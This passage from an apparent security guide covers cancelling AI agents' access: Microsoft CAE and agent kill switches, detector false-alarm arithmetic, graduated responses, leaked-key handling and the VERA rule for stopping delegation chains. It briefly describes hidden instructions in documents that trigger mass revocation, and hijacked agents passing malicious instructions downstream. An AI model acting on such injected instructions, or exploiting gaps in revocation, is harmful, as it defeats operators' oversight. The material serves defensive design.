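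CAE is much more limited for programs than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's general API for its cloud services, and excludes managed identities. It revokes access when the program's account is disabled, deleted or rated high risk. An administrator who decides that an application is compromised can trigger a revocation with one command, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes. These tokens last 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*. Microsoft's list of supported programs covers companies' own applications and doesn't mention agent identities, so Acme should check its agents' tokens for the CAE marker before relying on it.

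For emergencies, Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to disable a single agent or block every agent in the company. The company-wide block uses separate policies for agents acting as themselves, agents with their own user accounts, and people signing in to agents. Microsoft advises trying the policies first in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked. Acme should do this in advance because there is no time for it during an attack.

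### A thousand false alarms a day

Automatic cancellation is only as good as the alert that sets it off. Imagine a platform with a million agent sessions a day, ten of them hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which sounds accurate:

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

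share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If the platform revokes access after every alert, it stops nine attacks and interrupts about 1,000 legitimate agents. If analysts first spend ten minutes checking each alert, the platform needs 21 people working eight hours a day. Someone who uses the same detector on 2,000 sessions a day gets two false alarms a day and an alert for a real attack about every eight weeks. By then, people may have stopped taking the alerts seriously.

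Catching more attacks barely changes this, because a perfect catch rate would only raise the number caught from nine to ten. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one legitimate session in 111,000, a false-alarm rate 111 times lower than before.

A second signal can have a similar effect. If another detector with the same accuracy makes its mistakes independently of the first, about eight hostile sessions and one legitimate session set off both. In practice the mistakes are rarely independent. When Acme gives an agent a new kind of task, the agent may request unfamiliar resources, sign in more often and lack some of the permissions it needs, so several detectors can raise false alarms at once. Combining signals from different places helps more, such as an unusual request at the API and a decoy alert on the agent's machine.

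The numbers in this example are invented, and Acme needs real ones for its own agents. Microsoft's description of its agent detections includes no error rates. Acme can estimate the false alarm rate by running a detector in report-only mode for a few weeks, since nearly everything it flags will be legitimate activity. The catch rate is harder to measure because Acme would have to stage its own attacks.

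### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worth its cost when:

chance the alert is real × harm prevented > chance it is false × cost of the interruption

With the detector above, the harm has to be at least 111 times the cost of an interruption. An agent that can delete a production database meets that test easily, but one that only reads a meeting calendar may not. Weak evidence can still justify a response that costs a legitimate agent very little:

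| Response | Effect on Lena's agent | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | It can read her calendar but not change it | Some steps fail | One weak signal |
| Ask a person | It waits until she approves the action | A minute of her time, or a lost night if she's asleep | A weak signal before an action that is hard to undo |
| Pause | It has no access until someone has looked into the alert | The task stops but can resume | Two signals from different places |
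| Revoke | It loses its tokens and she has to connect it again | The task fails and she has to repeat the set-up | A used decoy, or a theft that someone has confirmed |

CAEP has events for these steps. A "token claims change" event can carry a new value for the scope, though the API has to apply it in place of the wider scope in the signed token. A "risk level change" event gives the risk as low, medium or high, with a reason, and the receiver chooses how to respond. Some products don't allow a graduated response. In Microsoft's overview of its early policies for agents, blocking was the only control available.

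For Acme, undoing a response quickly matters as much as acting quickly. If an administrator disables a user by mistake and immediately re-enables the account, the user typically regains access to SharePoint and Teams after 15 minutes and to Exchange after 35 to 40. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would send an event when the machine fails attestation, and it would destroy the agent's hardware keys after a revocation at the identity provider. A false alarm at the identity provider would therefore force Lena to register the agent again and sign a new mandate.

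Attackers can exploit a response that is too harsh. If one failed attempt to open a forbidden file revokes an agent's access, anyone who can get a hidden instruction into a document can shut down every agent that reads it.

### Secrets that leak in public

A working key in a public repository is much stronger evidence of a compromise than odd behaviour, so companies can respond to it automatically. GitHub searches public repositories for secrets in formats that participating companies have registered. When it finds one, it sends the issuer a signed message containing the secret and its location. The issuer checks whether the secret is genuine and, if it is, can cancel it immediately. This arrangement is much older than the Shared Signals Framework, but in both, one company notices the problem and another cancels the credential.

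It works only for secrets with a recognisable format, from issuers that take part. A database password has no standard format and often no issuer to notify. Some issuers only warn the owner, because cancelling the key could stop a legitimate service. GitHub can also reject a commit that contains a recognised secret before the secret becomes public.

AWS takes a middle course with its own keys. When it learns that a key is public, it can attach a quarantine policy to the user the key belongs to. The policy denies a fixed list of actions that thieves favour, such as launching virtual machines and creating new users, and leaves the key itself active. This protects the owner's other programs from a sudden failure, but it has three gaps:

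- Actions that aren't on the list still work if the user has permission for them.
- A thief who has already used the key to take on a role holds separate credentials, and a policy on the user doesn't affect those.
- The owner still has to delete the key, and Truffle Security's results suggest that many don't.

### Cancelling a chain of agents

When Lena's scheduling agent has passed work to other agents, cancelling its token may leave them running. Zhou and Zhang warn that a delegated agent can continue after the agent above it has changed its plans. Acme first has to work out which agents should stop.

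Suppose the scheduling agent has authorised a room-booking agent, which has authorised a catering agent at another company. Lena's travel agent may have authorised the room-booking agent too. She then withdraws the scheduling agent's authorisation of the room-booking agent:

| Method | If the travel agent also authorised room booking | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Both agents continue | Both agents stop |
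| Cancel everything further down the chain | Both stop | Both stop |
| Cancel everything further down, but only within Acme | Room booking stops, catering continues | Room booking stops, catering continues |

The second method interrupts legitimate work, and the third leaves an outside agent with authority it should have lost. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that gives the correct result in both cases. Draw each agent as a point and each authorisation as an arrow, starting from Lena. Then, for a withdrawn arrow e:

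agents to stop = agents reachable from Lena − agents still reachable without e

If Lena withdraws several authorisations at once, the system has to remove all their arrows before it recalculates. Suppose the room-booking agent is authorised by both the scheduling agent and the travel agent, and she withdraws both authorisations. A system that handled each withdrawal separately would find the other authorisation still in place and stop nobody. In random networks, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

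In VERA, each company signs the authorisations it gives and accepts, so a service can check the result without asking a central authority. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Cancelling everything further down the chain gave the correct result in 35.7% of withdrawals. Cancelling only within one company was correct in 49%, and missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a company boundary. For a network of 2,000 agents, finding the agents to stop took about two milliseconds and checking the signed proof took about half a second. A service does this once per cancellation, not on every call.

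Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often these errors happen in real systems. Shared agents seem common, though. They also extracted 47 workflows from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of those workflows contained an agent with more than one agent above it.

Under the rule, any one authorisation is enough. That's reasonable when Lena no longer needs the scheduling agent's help, but not when an attacker has taken over that agent. The hijacked agent may already have given the room-booking agent malicious instructions, which the room-booking agent could still carry out under the travel agent's authorisation. After a hijacking, Acme should therefore pause the room-booking agent regardless of the rule and check what it has been asked to do.

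VERA determines which agents should stop and leaves delivery of the news to another system, which could be the Shared Signals Framework. Until the news arrives, the agents continue at full speed:

calls after cancellation = calls per second × (delivery time + time the service reuses old results)

An agent that makes ten calls a second can make up to 450 more before it loses access if the signal takes 15 seconds to arrive and the service rechecks the agent's authority every 30 seconds. Cancelling access also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the catering agent ordered lunch for 40 people one minute before it lost access, the order stands until someone at Acme cancels it.
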